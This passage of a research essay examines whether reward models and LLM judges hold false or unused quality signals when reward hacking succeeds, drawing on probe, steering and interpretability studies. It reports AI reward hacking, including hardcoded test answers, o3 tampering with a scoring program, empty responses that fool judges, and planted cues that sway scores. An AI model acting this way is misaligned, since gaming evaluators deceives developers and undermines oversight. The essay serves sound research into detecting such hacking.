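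The difference might come from GPT-5-mini's writing style rather than the flaw, since GPT-5-mini rewrote all the flawed legal answers but not the sound ones. A direction could therefore partly reflect that style. To check this, researchers could ask GPT-5-mini to rewrite sound answers without adding a flaw, and see whether the edited head gives the rewritten answers lower scores.

Length might also explain the improvement. The flawed legal answers had almost the same number of words as the sound ones, but citations break up into many tokens. For one model, the answers with invented cases were about 44 tokens longer on average. To check for such effects, the researchers computed a "style direction" from the difference between long and short sound answers. It overlapped with the flaw directions (average cosine similarity 0.40). But removing the style direction alone lowered the rate of correct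 rankings on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, so length and elaboration do not explain the improvement by themselves.

Removing each flaw direction without its style component raised the rate by 5.3 points, while removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that several features interact. A simpler explanation is that the rate counts only pairs whose order changes. If a flawed answer leads by 1.0 and removing either part of the direction cuts that lead by 0.6, the ranking changes only when both parts are removed.

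The directions seem to reflect particular ways in which legal answers went wrong, with some overlap, rather than general low quality. If they marked bad answers in general, removing them should have helped with most other kinds of flaw. For answers to a different question from the one asked, the rate rose in six of the eight models, by about 6 points on average across all eight. For answers whose polished writing hides an error, it rose in three models, stayed the same in one and fell in four.

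### Which of the three cases fits

The results count against one version of the false quality signal, in which a model uses a single estimate of quality for all answers and overestimates the flawed one. Suppose the sound answer has the state (2, 1) and the flawed answer (3, 1), so they differ only in estimated quality. An edit with α = 1.25 puts the sound answer ahead, 0.5 to 0.25, but only by changing the weight on quality from 1 to −0.25. The new head would then rank ordinary answers backwards, scoring an excellent answer with the state (4, 1) at 0 and a poor one with the state (1, 1) at 0.75.

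Liu and colleagues saw no such collapse. On flaws they had not targeted, the rate fell by less than 2 points in three models and rose in the other five. (They write that it rose in all eight.) Scores on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose in seven of the eight. The RM-Bench gains are weaker evidence, because the researchers considered RM-Bench when choosing the strength of each edit.

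A narrower internal state could still be false, such as one that normally indicates that legal authority supports a claim. An invented case might trigger that state in a reward model. Removing the state's influence on the score would leave most other rankings intact. To find such a state, researchers would need to show that it responds to real authority in general, not just to the format of a citation.

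The results are consistent with a reward model that encodes answer quality but doesn't use it in the score, or with one that doesn't encode quality at all, because surface features alone could make the hidden states of sound and flawed answers differ.

### Unusual answers and bad answers

A method that needs no labels for individual flaws might come closer to what a reward model itself registers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM, which squeezes each answer into a compressed representation before scoring it. Training aims to maximise

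I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the pair of answers, S the compressed representation and Y the human preference between them. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards representations that predict the preference. The second penalizes them for keeping other details of the answers, and β sets how heavily.

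The researchers compared answers from language models before and after training against a reward model. They measured how far each answer's representation s lay from the answers produced before that training, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

Here μ is the average representation of the earlier answers, and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. If the earlier answers vary independently along two axes, with a standard deviation of 10 on the first and 1 on the second, an answer 5 units from the average has a distance of 0.5 if it differs along the first axis and 5 if it differs along the second. The distance is therefore large for answers that differ from the average in ways the earlier ones rarely did.

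Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers were outliers by this measure, while ordinary answers from the trained models stayed close to the earlier ones. In the comparison Miao and colleagues show, the simpler Euclidean and cosine distances did not separate the groups clearly. The share of outliers was low early in training, then rose sharply, which makes it a useful warning that a policy has begun to exploit its reward model.

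But the formula measures distance from what the language model used to write, not quality, so an exceptionally good answer could be as far away as a terrible one. The ordinary answers are some evidence against this worry, because they show that training can change a policy without making all its answers outliers. A more direct test would be to give InfoRM outstanding answers by human experts and see whether they are outliers too.

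The researchers identified hacked answers by asking GPT-4 to look for excessive caution, replies that miss the point, and wordy or repetitive text. Answers with these faults are often both bad and unlike what the language model wrote before. A hacked answer that read like a typical earlier answer but contained one false statement might not stand out. RewardHackBench consists largely of answers with this kind of subtle flaw, so it would be a good test of whether InfoRM's outliers are bad or just unusual.

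Many of the hacked answers came from policies trained against an ordinary reward model, and the researchers then examined them with InfoRM. Those outliers therefore show what InfoRM registered about answers that had exploited a different reward model. Training with InfoRM reduced hacking, but some hacked answers remained, particularly on prompts designed to test harmlessness, and these were also outliers.

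Outliers in the ordinary reward model's representations did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Miao and colleagues conclude that the pattern is specific to InfoRM's compressed representation. The comparison relies on plots of the representations, so it doesn't show that the ordinary model lacked the information, and a trained probe might still find it. But the result means we can't take what InfoRM registers as evidence about reward models in general.

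Even in InfoRM, the score r does not use the distance D. The researchers add it by training the policy on r − γD instead of r alone, where γ sets the size of the penalty. They show that this amounts to pessimism about unfamiliar answers, which means assuming the worst where there is little data. This caution doesn't require concluding that an answer is bad, just as a bank can hold an unusual payment for review without concluding that it is fraudulent. InfoRM's outliers therefore resemble an unused signal that an answer is unfamiliar. Whether they also indicate quality depends on how often unfamiliar answers are bad.

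Signs of hacking can also appear inside the policy. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added up the absolute values of the numbers entering a policy's final layer, and did the same for the numbers leaving it. The difference between the two totals grew during training and was especially large for hacked answers. This may help developers detect hacking, but because the measurement comes from the policy, it doesn't show what the reward model registered.

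### Features for good and bad content

Other researchers have tried to break a reward model's activations down into features that people can name. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built this into the reward model itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, discarded the later layers, and trained a reward head on the autoencoder's features using human preferences. The score is

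r = Σᵢ zᵢ · wᵢ

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. Only a small share of the features are active for any one answer, so researchers can see which of them raised or lowered its score.

Among the features with negative weights, one responded to advice on hacking, stealing credit cards and destroying evidence, and another to offensive text. This reward model therefore registers some bad content and lowers the score in response, as a working quality signal should. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the features also respond to reward-hacked outputs, so the result doesn't show what happens inside the model when it overrates an answer.

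The feature names may also be imprecise. GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages that activated each feature. It described one feature with a positive weight as concerning ethical considerations, but the passages included a routine closing line inviting the user to ask more questions, so the feature might partly represent politeness. The feature for offensive text also responded to a mild joke about three men in a bar, so it might partly represent informality. If the first feature does partly represent politeness, a policy could raise its score by closing every answer politely, without becoming more ethical.

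*SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model instead of building a new one. It looks for safety-related features in the activations for chosen and rejected answers, and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean up preference data. This is closer to what we need to study overrated answers, because the reward model was not designed around the features. But a feature that distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones in the training data might still fail on an answer that a policy found by exploiting the model.

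Sorting texts by their reward can also produce misleading features. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the texts chosen as examples of good reasoning had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the bad ones. A feature that separates the two groups could represent good reasoning, length, or whether the writer finished the solution.

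### Contributions and causes

Finding a quality feature in a reward model would still leave open whether the score depends on it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested one tempting shortcut. In the networks studied, the last hidden state is the sum of the numbers representing the input token and the outputs of 64 components, two for each of 32 layers. Because the reward head is linear, the score splits in the same way:

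r = w · h₀ + w · c₁ + w · c₂ + … + w · c₆₄ + b

where h₀ represents the input token, each c is a component's output and b is a constant. One might expect the components with the largest terms to matter most for the score.

To test whether large terms identified the important components, Nadaf took a pair of answers, replaced one component's output for the better answer with its output for the worse one, and recomputed the score. The average rank correlation between term size and the change in score was −0.26 for the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For one pair, the largest term was 5.6 points and came from the last layer, but replacing the last layers' outputs barely changed the score. Replacing one output in the first layer changed it by 30.3 points.

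The test used only three pairs per model, one for each of three aspects of quality, so the exact figures may not hold up. The basic problem is still easy to understand, because later components can compensate when one of them changes, and every later layer depends on the first. The large effect in the first layer also doesn't mean that the model evaluates quality there, since replacing that layer's output probably does much the same as replacing the answer's words.

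This result limits what researchers can infer about earlier layers. Even if a feature in the middle of a network responds to a flaw and points toward a low score, the model may compute the same score without it. To call the feature a quality signal that the model uses, in Harding's sense, researchers have to change it and see whether the score changes. The result does not undermine Liu and colleagues' edit, because nothing comes between the reward head and the score.

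Nadaf also computed directions for six concepts, including confidence and hedging, from contrasting pairs of texts. In the Skywork model, adding any of the six to the activations raised the score. This is odd for confidence and hedging, since more confident texts usually hedge less. The two directions may share something else, such as the effort that went into the text. The size of each effect was almost exactly proportional to how closely the direction aligned with the reward head. A linear head would produce this result for any direction added just before it, so the effects are little evidence that the directions represent the concepts they are named for.

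Nadaf suggests removing a concept such as agreement or verbosity from the reward head and then training a policy against the edited model. Neither Nadaf nor Liu and colleagues tested whether the benefits would carry over to training, so that remains an open question. The experiment could also help show what Liu and colleagues' directions represent. With a strength above 1, the edited head raises the score of any answer that moves in the direction opposite to the flaw. If the direction for missing caveats reflects a judgement that an answer is overconfident, the policy should learn to add caveats where the law is uncertain. If it reflects only the number of caveats, the policy could raise its score by adding them even where the law is clear.

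## What LLM judges register when their verdict is wrong

An LLM judge may carry information about an answer that its verdict doesn't reflect. Researchers can look for this information in the judge's activations, as they do with a reward model. A judge can also write out reasons for its verdict, and those reasons may be true or false.

### Accurate probes on inaccurate judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram studied 64 openly available evaluators: 50 LLM judges, nine scalar reward models, and five very large judges that they used only to check whether the results held at that scale. Their main test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers with human labels. In this part, the worse answer looks better, often because it is longer or more polished.

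On average, the judges agreed with the human labels on 48.3% of pairs, slightly below chance. Averaging the results over both orders of each pair lowered agreement to 45.6%. A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time, so a bias towards one position had partly hidden a bias towards longer answers. The same judges had a median agreement of 89% on easy pairs, so they were not simply bad at the task.

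The researchers then trained a probe on each judge's activations, using the human labels for some pairs, and tested it on others. The probes agreed with the labels on 84.6% of pairs, with no change to the judges' own weights. A judge's confidence, measured as the margin by which it preferred one verdict, was worse than chance at predicting whether that verdict was right.

Researchers read these verdicts from the judges' logits, not from text the judges wrote. Villuri and colleagues found that such forced verdicts can differ from what a judge concludes when it finishes its text, so part of the gap may reflect how researchers read the output. Random variation in the verdicts explains little of the gap. In a smaller comparison of six judges on four benchmarks, taking the majority of five sampled verdicts raised average agreement only from 56.8% to 58.1%. Telling the judges to ignore length and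 position raised it to 61.7%, and a simple probe reached 68.2%.

### Whether the probes learned length

The probes may just have learned to pick the shorter answer, which is the correct choice 79.9% of the time on adversarial LLMBar.

To address this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and removed from the activations whatever these features could predict. For example, if one number in the activations rose by 2 for every extra 100 words, they would subtract that trend before training the probe. The probes then agreed with the human labels on 68.6% of pairs, compared with 50.7% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For all 50 judges, the probe beat its shuffled control. On a set of pairs balanced for length, the probes agreed with the human labels 68.4% of the time, and the judges' verdicts did so 48.2% of the time.

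A little over half of the probes' advantage over guessing therefore remained after the correction. This is good evidence that the activations contained information about more than length, but we can't tell from it exactly how much they contained about quality. The probes could still have used features that nobody measured, such as phrasing common in the worse answers. But the correction may also have removed information about quality, because quality and length were correlated in this benchmark.

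Like the edited reward heads of Liu and colleagues, the probes learned from human labels which answers were better. If a probe had found the judge's general estimate of quality, it should work on other benchmarks too. But when tested on a benchmark left out of training, the probes beat the judges' verdicts on only one benchmark of eight. A version trained on pooled datasets did better, gaining about 3 percentage points.

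Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity is meant to catch this kind of failure. Length may partly explain it, since a probe that learned to score short answers higher on one benchmark would do badly where longer answers are better. Repeating the test with surface features removed would show whether the remaining signal of quality is general or differs for each benchmark.

### Benchmarks without a gap

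Across all eight benchmarks of paired answers, the probes helped most where length alone predicted the human label:

| Benchmark | Length alone | Judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
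| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The gap disappeared on JudgeBench and reversed on HH-RLHF. It was also absent on two benchmarks in Indian languages where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this last result, because neither position nor relative length can affect a judge that sees only one answer. They conclude that reading a judge's activations helps when the error arises at the output stage, and that surface features are one common cause of such errors.

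Length could produce the same pattern by directly helping the probes, which can use it most easily where it predicts the label. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predicted the label 98% of the time. With those features removed, a probe did only 8.6 points better than one trained on shuffled labels. If the shuffled control scored about 50%, as it did on LLMBar, that probe was right about 59% of the time, less often than the judges. The LLMBar result is therefore much stronger evidence of information missing from the verdicts than the larger RewardBench 2 figure.

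On JudgeBench, both the judges and the probes did little better than guessing. The judges' activations may have carried no information about which answer was better, or only information that these probes couldn't extract.

### Three claims about what judges use

The probe results support only the first of the researchers' three claims, that a probe can decode the human preference from a judge's activations. They don't show whether the activations affect the verdict or whether the judge used the decoded information.

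To test whether activations affect the verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judges during evaluation. In one experiment, they ran a judge on the same pair of answers in the opposite order, copied its activations at one layer into the original run, and then ran the remaining layers. For the median judge, the earliest layer at which this usually changed the verdict was 58% of the way through the network. When they applied the judge's output step directly to intermediate layers, the final verdict did not appear until about 91% of the way through.

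So the activations that determine the verdict are in place well before the verdict is readable. But copying a state copies everything in it, including the positions of the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that information about quality determined the verdict.

Other edits were more targeted. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing a direction associated with length changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

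This last edit did not change the verdicts' agreement with the human labels. If the judge had been adding a bonus for length to an estimate of quality, and the bonus outweighed the estimate when the worse answer was longer, removing the bonus should have made the verdicts more accurate. The result suggests that the verdicts were not drawing on the information the probes had found, although the edit might also have removed some information about quality that overlapped with length.

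On the adversarial pairs, applying the output step to intermediate layers gave the wrong verdict at every depth, so the judges do not seem to have favoured the right answer first and then switched. Only a trained probe could recover the right verdict. The depth at which an edit could change a judge's verdict was also almost unrelated to how much a probe improved on that judge (rank correlation 0.06).

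Activations, including those that carry position and length bias, therefore affect verdicts, but it is not yet known whether the judges used the information that the probes decoded, so Mukherjee and Sitaram avoid saying that a judge "knows" the right answer. Finding out would require applying something like Harding's test of use to the decoded information. For now, the LLMBar results look more like an unused quality signal than a false one. Calling it a "quality" signal also goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the probes predicted what human annotators preferred.

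The nine scalar reward models showed a similar gap. In a middle layer, the best readout of the reward had a rank correlation of 0.355 with the human labels, compared with 0.055 for the final score. This fits the evidence from Liu and colleagues' edits that reward heads can leave useful information out of the score. The evidence is weaker here than for judges, because the researchers do not report the same controls for surface features, and the best of many layers tends to look good partly by chance.

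### Cues that make scores unfair

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, instead tested cues that are not supposed to affect a judge's score. They asked seven judges to score answers from 1 to 10, then added cues such as "GPT-2:" before an answer or a note that "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". Four of the seven kinds of cue left the answer itself unchanged.

Negative cues lowered the scores given by all seven judges. Positive cues had much less effect. The only one that clearly raised scores was a statement that the author had carefully revised the answer, which added about 0.8 points on average for the judge Llama-3.1-8B.

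To find out what happened inside three of the judges, the researchers compared activations for the same answer with and without the cue. They used cases where the cue had moved the score by at least two points, and summarised the differences as a direction v for each kind of cue. They then added a multiple of this direction to the judge's activations at one layer:

h′ = h + α · v

The tests used three kinds of negative cue. A positive α gave answers without a cue scores like those of answers with one, and a negative α brought answers with a cue nearly back to their original scores. The judge's output remained valid in at least 93% of cases, and random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

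The experiment goes further than a probe because it can both raise and lower the score. Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to control the score, not that the judge normally uses it to reach a biased score.

It is unclear whether the direction represents quality. If every negative cue worked by lowering a single internal estimate of quality, the directions for different cues should be interchangeable. Replacing one cue's direction with another's made the effect 2 to 2.5 times smaller, but it was still 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than with a random direction, so the directions partly overlap. The shared part could be an estimate of quality that several cues distort, which would be a false quality signal, or just a common path by which different cues affect the score.

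Activations can also register a cue that does not change the score. A classifier could almost perfectly distinguish answers with negative cues from those without, even though many of the cues left the score unchanged. Predicting which scores would fall was harder. On three benchmarks held out from training, each comparison paired an answer whose score fell with one whose score did not. A simple predictor based on the bias directions gave the first answer a higher risk in 82% of comparisons, while a language model given only the text did so in about 63%.

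### Reviews as evidence

Xu and colleagues count any response to these cues as bias, because the answer's content is the same. But some of the cues bear on the answer's quality, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. A sensible person might take that note into account, and if the figure was made up, they would have been deceived in the ordinary way, by false evidence.

The scores give a rough check on whether Llama-3.1-8B responded to the note's content. The note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered its scores by 1.56 points on average. A note that "92% of reviewers found this helpful" also lowered them, by 0.46 points, although someone who simply believed the reviewers would have raised the score. The difference of 1.1 points suggests that the judge was sensitive to the reviewers' opinion, but the judge also seems to have penalized answers for having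 a note at all.

This makes the invented reviews a better candidate for deceiving a judge than most hacked outputs, though they mostly make it underrate a good answer. An output that a policy learns in training must raise its score, and of the positive cues, only the claim of careful revision clearly raised scores. The steering tests did not cover that claim, so the internal evidence from Xu and colleagues is indirect for overrated answers.

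### Words for hacked answers

Probes and bias directions also share the limitation that researchers decide in advance what to look for. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the description from the model. The paper is mainly about detecting uncertainty in language models, but an appendix applies the method to reward hacking.

They took 100 pairs of answers from an existing dataset. In each pair, one answer does the task and the other, the hacked answer, games the stated scoring method. One hacked answer explains photosynthesis and adds that the explanation "deserves a high clarity score". The researchers fed each answer to three language models as if the model had just written it, and recorded the activations at the end.

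For 70 of the pairs, they averaged the difference between the activations for the hacked and genuine answers. They translated this difference into words using an estimate of how a change in a middle layer would affect the words the model produces later. The words included "joke", "fake" and "parody" for the model Magistral, "ironically" and "absurd" for Gemma 4, and "supposedly" and "sinister" for Qwen3.5.

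The researchers built a new direction from these words and tested it on the remaining 30 pairs. Given a random hacked answer and a random genuine one, the direction gave the hacked answer a higher value 90% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. It worked equally well on kinds of cheating they had left out when choosing the words (91% to 97%), while length alone scored about 60%.

These words resemble a recognisable reaction more than anything a probe provides. A person who reads a request for a high clarity score in the middle of a biology answer might also think it was a joke. But the direction did worst on plausible invented citations and excessive politeness, which look like ordinary text. Braun and colleagues conclude that it picks up absurdity and pretence, not an intention to cheat. An answer that fools a careful reader probably doesn't look strange.

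The models were also not asked to evaluate the answers and gave no verdict, so the result doesn't show a judge overlooking something it had registered. Researchers could test for this by asking the same models to grade the hacked answers. If an answer received a high grade while the activations still pointed towards "fake", the signal would be unused. If a plausible invented citation instead activated a state that normally indicates a well-supported claim, that would be much better evidence of a false quality signal.

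### Judges that give reasons

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) says that a judge's output can be a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. A judge that gives only a number is much like a reward model. The case for saying a judge is deceived seems stronger when it writes out reasons, because they can contain specific false statements, such as "The response correctly calculates that the train arrives at noon." We could also ask the judge what the response said about the train and check whether its answers are consistent.

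The reasons can also affect the verdict, because a language model generates each token using the text it has already written as input. If a judge writes a false statement about an answer before giving its verdict, the statement may lead it to the wrong verdict, much as a false belief leads a person to a bad decision. A scalar reward model has no comparable intermediate text.

But a model can write a false sentence without being in any state that resembles believing it. Judges that accept empty answers are a useful test. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge received a question, the correct reference answer and a response, and had to determine whether the response matched the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered the problem when a policy in training began producing little more than openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which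 the judge kept rewarding.

They then tested judges on ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, punctuation and "Solution" in several languages. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the failed training run, accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. Yet Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses.

If the judges had simply answered too hastily, reasoning first should have helped. The researchers asked two judges to reason before giving a verdict and took the majority of five attempts. The table shows how often they accepted the empty responses:

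| Questions | Qwen2.5-72B, verdict only | Qwen2.5-72B, reasons and vote | Qwen2.5-7B, verdict only | Qwen2.5-7B, reasons and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 34.6% |
| General reasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 15.2% | 23.9% |
| Primary-school maths | 87.6% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| High-school maths | 78.7% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 51.6% |
| Olympiad-level maths | 54.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
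| Average | 66.8% | 50.9% | 12.6% | 40.4% |

Reasoning helped the larger judge on average but made the smaller one much worse. (The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the vote.)

In mathematics, with reasons, both judges accepted empty responses most often on the easiest problems and least often on the hardest. Perhaps they solved the problem themselves, found that their solution matched the reference, and credited the response with it. They would then make this mistake mainly on problems they could solve.

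Another result fits this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge nothing to solve, the larger judge's rate of accepting empty responses fell from 87.6% to 0% on primary-school maths and from 78.7% to 2.8% on high-school maths. On general reasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation can't cover every case. Reading the judges' reasons would test it more directly. If the explanation is right, those reasons should contain worked solutions that the judge attributes to an empty response.

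If the explanation is right, a judge that gives reasons could be mistaken in a more specific way than a reward model, because it could falsely state that a response contains a solution. But under the evidence condition, the empty response would not have deceived the judge. Similarly, a tired teacher who works out a sum and then ticks a blank page has made a mistake about the page, although the page gave her no reason to think the pupil had solved the sum.

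Invented evidence could produce a case that resembles deceiving a person more closely than any considered so far. Suppose a judge reads a false claim that an answer has passed expert review, writes "Experts have confirmed this result", and raises the answer's grade for that reason. This would meet the evidence condition, and the judge would have stated the falsehood that misled it.

It still matters whether the verdict depends on the reasons, because a judge might settle on a verdict first and then write reasons to support it. An appendix by Mukherjee and Sitaram gives a figure of about 0.80 for judges committing to a verdict before their reasoning, but they don't explain how they measured it. Researchers could test this by stopping a judge partway through its reasoning, changing the false sentence "Experts have confirmed this result" to "No expert has checked this result", and letting it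 continue. If the grade stayed the same, the false sentence would not have affected it, even if it sounded like a belief.

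## Exploiting a reward model compared with passing a unit test

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that sorts any list of numbers into ascending order. Two unit tests check that the function turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3] and [5, 4] into [4, 5]. The agent submits a function that looks up the two test inputs in a table and returns the stored answers. It returns any other list unchanged, so [2, 1] stays [2, 1].

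A unit test, a scalar reward model, an LLM judge or a human reviewer might accept this function even though the code is bad, but not all of them would have represented anything false in doing so.

### One bad function and four evaluators

The unit test runs the function on the two lists and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If T is the set of lists in the tests, a pass means that

f(x) = sort(x) for every x in T

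The developer wants to know whether f(x) = sort(x) for every list x, but the test checks only the lists in T. A function that sorts will pass, and so will one that gives the correct output only for the lists in T. In the second case the test result is still true, because the outputs on T do match. The false conclusion that the function sorts is not part of the test result, but an inference made by whoever reads it.

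A scalar reward model processes the request and the code as text, without running the function. Its score depends on the features of the text that it learned to respond to in training. These might include a sensible function name, tidy comments, or the absence of any step that compares two numbers, which a sorting function normally needs. The model represents something false if it computes a high internal estimate that the code does what the developer asked, but not if tidy comments alone raised the score.

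*Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that check code, describes the benchmark RM-Bench as a test of whether reward models respond to subtle differences in content and resist differences in style. One could test stored answers the same way, by writing tidy and untidy versions of both the lookup table and a real sorting function and scoring all four. A reward model that tracked only tidiness would score the two tidy versions higher and give the table and the real function equal scores when they were equally tidy.

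An LLM judge also reads the code as text, but its instructions affect what it looks for, and it can write down a conclusion that is true or false. If a function just returns stored answers for two inputs, for example, the conclusion "this function sorts the list correctly" would be false. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems with tests that the agents could read and edit. They then asked seven language models to classify the submitted code as a reward hack, a heuristic that works only in some cases, or a legitimate attempt. On problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-4.1 and a later version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors when checked against human review, while GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks.

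The data contained only 12 hacks, too few to rank the better judges. The prompt also included a direct question about hacking. A judge grading the code's quality instead might never check whether the answers came from a table.

A human reviewer who reads the sorting function will see the table. If she looks only at the test results, she will probably believe that the function sorts. This ordinary false belief meets the evidence condition, because passing tests are evidence of working code and the stored answers produced the passes. On the traditional definition, the agent would also have to intend her to believe it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, says that even when reading the code, a reviewer may need familiarity with the task and careful reading to recognise a hack.

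### Whether estimating quality makes a difference

Reward models may differ from tests in whether they can be deceived. Deceiving something requires putting it into a state that represents something falsely. The sorting tests' states represent only two outputs, and they remain accurate when a function returns stored answers. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and estimating quality is a good way to do that. If it does estimate quality, a bad function may score well by causing it to overestimate the function's quality. Exploiting the reward model would then be closer to deceiving a person than passing the tests would be.

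*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) combines the two evaluators by replacing the program that runs unit tests with a language model that reads the code and predicts whether each test would pass. The model applies the same narrow standard as the tests, but it can be wrong. For example, it might predict that a buggy function returns [1, 2, 3] when it returns [1, 3, 2], a mistake that running the test would expose.

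The lookup table would not cause this kind of mistake in a model that predicts whether code will pass the unit test, because the table does pass. A model that estimates whether the function sorts would be wrong to give the same table a high value. So an exploit fools an evaluator only if it makes the evaluator's estimate wrong.

A test that actually runs can also give a false result if someone interferes with it. In one case METR describes, OpenAI's o3 changed how the scoring program compared values so that every comparison came out equal. The result "these outputs match" was then false, but o3 produced it by changing the scorer, which is tampering rather than deception under the evidence condition.

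One objection to the argument is that a reward model's estimate may track only surface features. *The Verification Horizon* reports that models trained to build web pages learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores, when the judges saw only the source code and screenshots. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser did not reward length in this way.

If the first judges responded to length alone, they measured it correctly and made no false estimate of anything else. But the result also fits the argument, because longer code might have led the judges to estimate that the page had more working features, which they could not check from a screenshot. Adding code that plainly never runs would help separate these explanations. If it raised the score as much as code that seems to add a feature, length would be the better explanation.

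Something called a reward model also doesn't necessarily estimate quality. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, created what they call a reward model loophole by making the reward function accept either the correct answer to a maths problem or any negative number. The models they trained learned to put a minus sign in front of their final answers. The rule about negative numbers is hand-written and estimates nothing, so a minus sign cannot cause it to make a false estimate. The researchers still count these responses as hacked, because they would fail without the loophole. A report that a policy hacked its reward therefore doesn't establish whether the evaluator had a false state.

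The reward model could also carry the correct information but not use it. The judges in the *EvilGenie* experiments could usually recognise stored answers when asked. A reward model built from a similar language model might register the lookup table in its activations and still score it highly. Measurements inside other evaluators have found some signs of unused information. In that case, the exploit would work because of how the model computes its score, without giving the model a false estimate.

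Developers want a high score from a reward model to mean "this is good code", just as they want a pass on a unit test to mean "this function sorts". If an undeserved high score is false for that reason, so is an undeserved pass, and the two cases do not differ. The argument that they differ works only if the reward model has an internal estimate that is wrong and that affects the score. This can be true for some exploits of some reward models, but it is not true of reward models in general.

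The most difficult objection is that a good test suite can define the standard more exactly than a reward model is ever likely to represent it. A good suite for sorting would generate thousands of random lists and check that each output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Those two properties define sorting, and the lookup table would fail the suite almost at once.

Other bad functions could still pass. For example, a function that sorts only lists of up to 50 numbers could pass if no random list is longer. *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it sorts. Many test suites are far weaker than this limit requires. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training coding models, in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at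 least one wrong solution.

Hidden tests don't catch everything either. Gabor and colleagues found three cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a heuristic that did not solve the problem in general. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) checked programs for graphics processors against four kinds of hidden inputs. An audit in which two LLM judges read the code led to six confirmed hacks among the 453 programs that passed and seemed to run faster than the standard version.

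A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that the two evaluators reach their verdicts differently. A test suite passes a function when every check succeeds, so if the checks are accurate, the pass is too. A reward model combines inconclusive clues. It could correctly detect that the function has a sensible name, that its comments describe sorting and that it returns a list, and still wrongly estimate that it sorts. People who are deceived often make the same kind of mistake, drawing a false conclusion from accurate observations.

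But a programmer could make a test suite do this as well. Suppose half of all submitted functions sort correctly and always pass, while 5% of the others pass. A short script could then convert each pass into a probability:

P(sorts | pass) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

The script would output a 95% probability that the lookup table sorts, but few people would say that the table had deceived the script. Estimating quality from incomplete evidence is therefore not enough to make a system a victim of deception. If a reward model differs from this script, it must be because its estimate has a meaning of its own, perhaps from training, beyond what a programmer gave it. Philosophers disagree about when a system's output has such a meaning. A reward model with a false quality estimate would be closer to a deceived person than a unit test is, but it might be no closer than the script.

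### The people behind a grader

On a rival view, an exploit can deceive only the people who rely on the grader, so the grader's internal states don't matter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahon considers someone who types false answers into a bank's cash machine. He allows that this can be a lie, but one told to people through the machine, not to the machine itself. Answers stored in a lookup table could likewise deceive the developer through a unit test or a reward model. This would explain why passing a test with such a table can seem deceptive even though a test has no beliefs. It would also make exploiting a reward model no closer to deception than exploiting a test.

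Mahon's example is about lying, however, and a person can lie without deceiving anyone. The customer may have lied to the bank's staff even if no employee ever sees her answers, but in that case she has not deceived them. The encyclopedia also records an objection that people can lie to a robot directly. Even if they can, they can deceive the robot only if it has beliefs.

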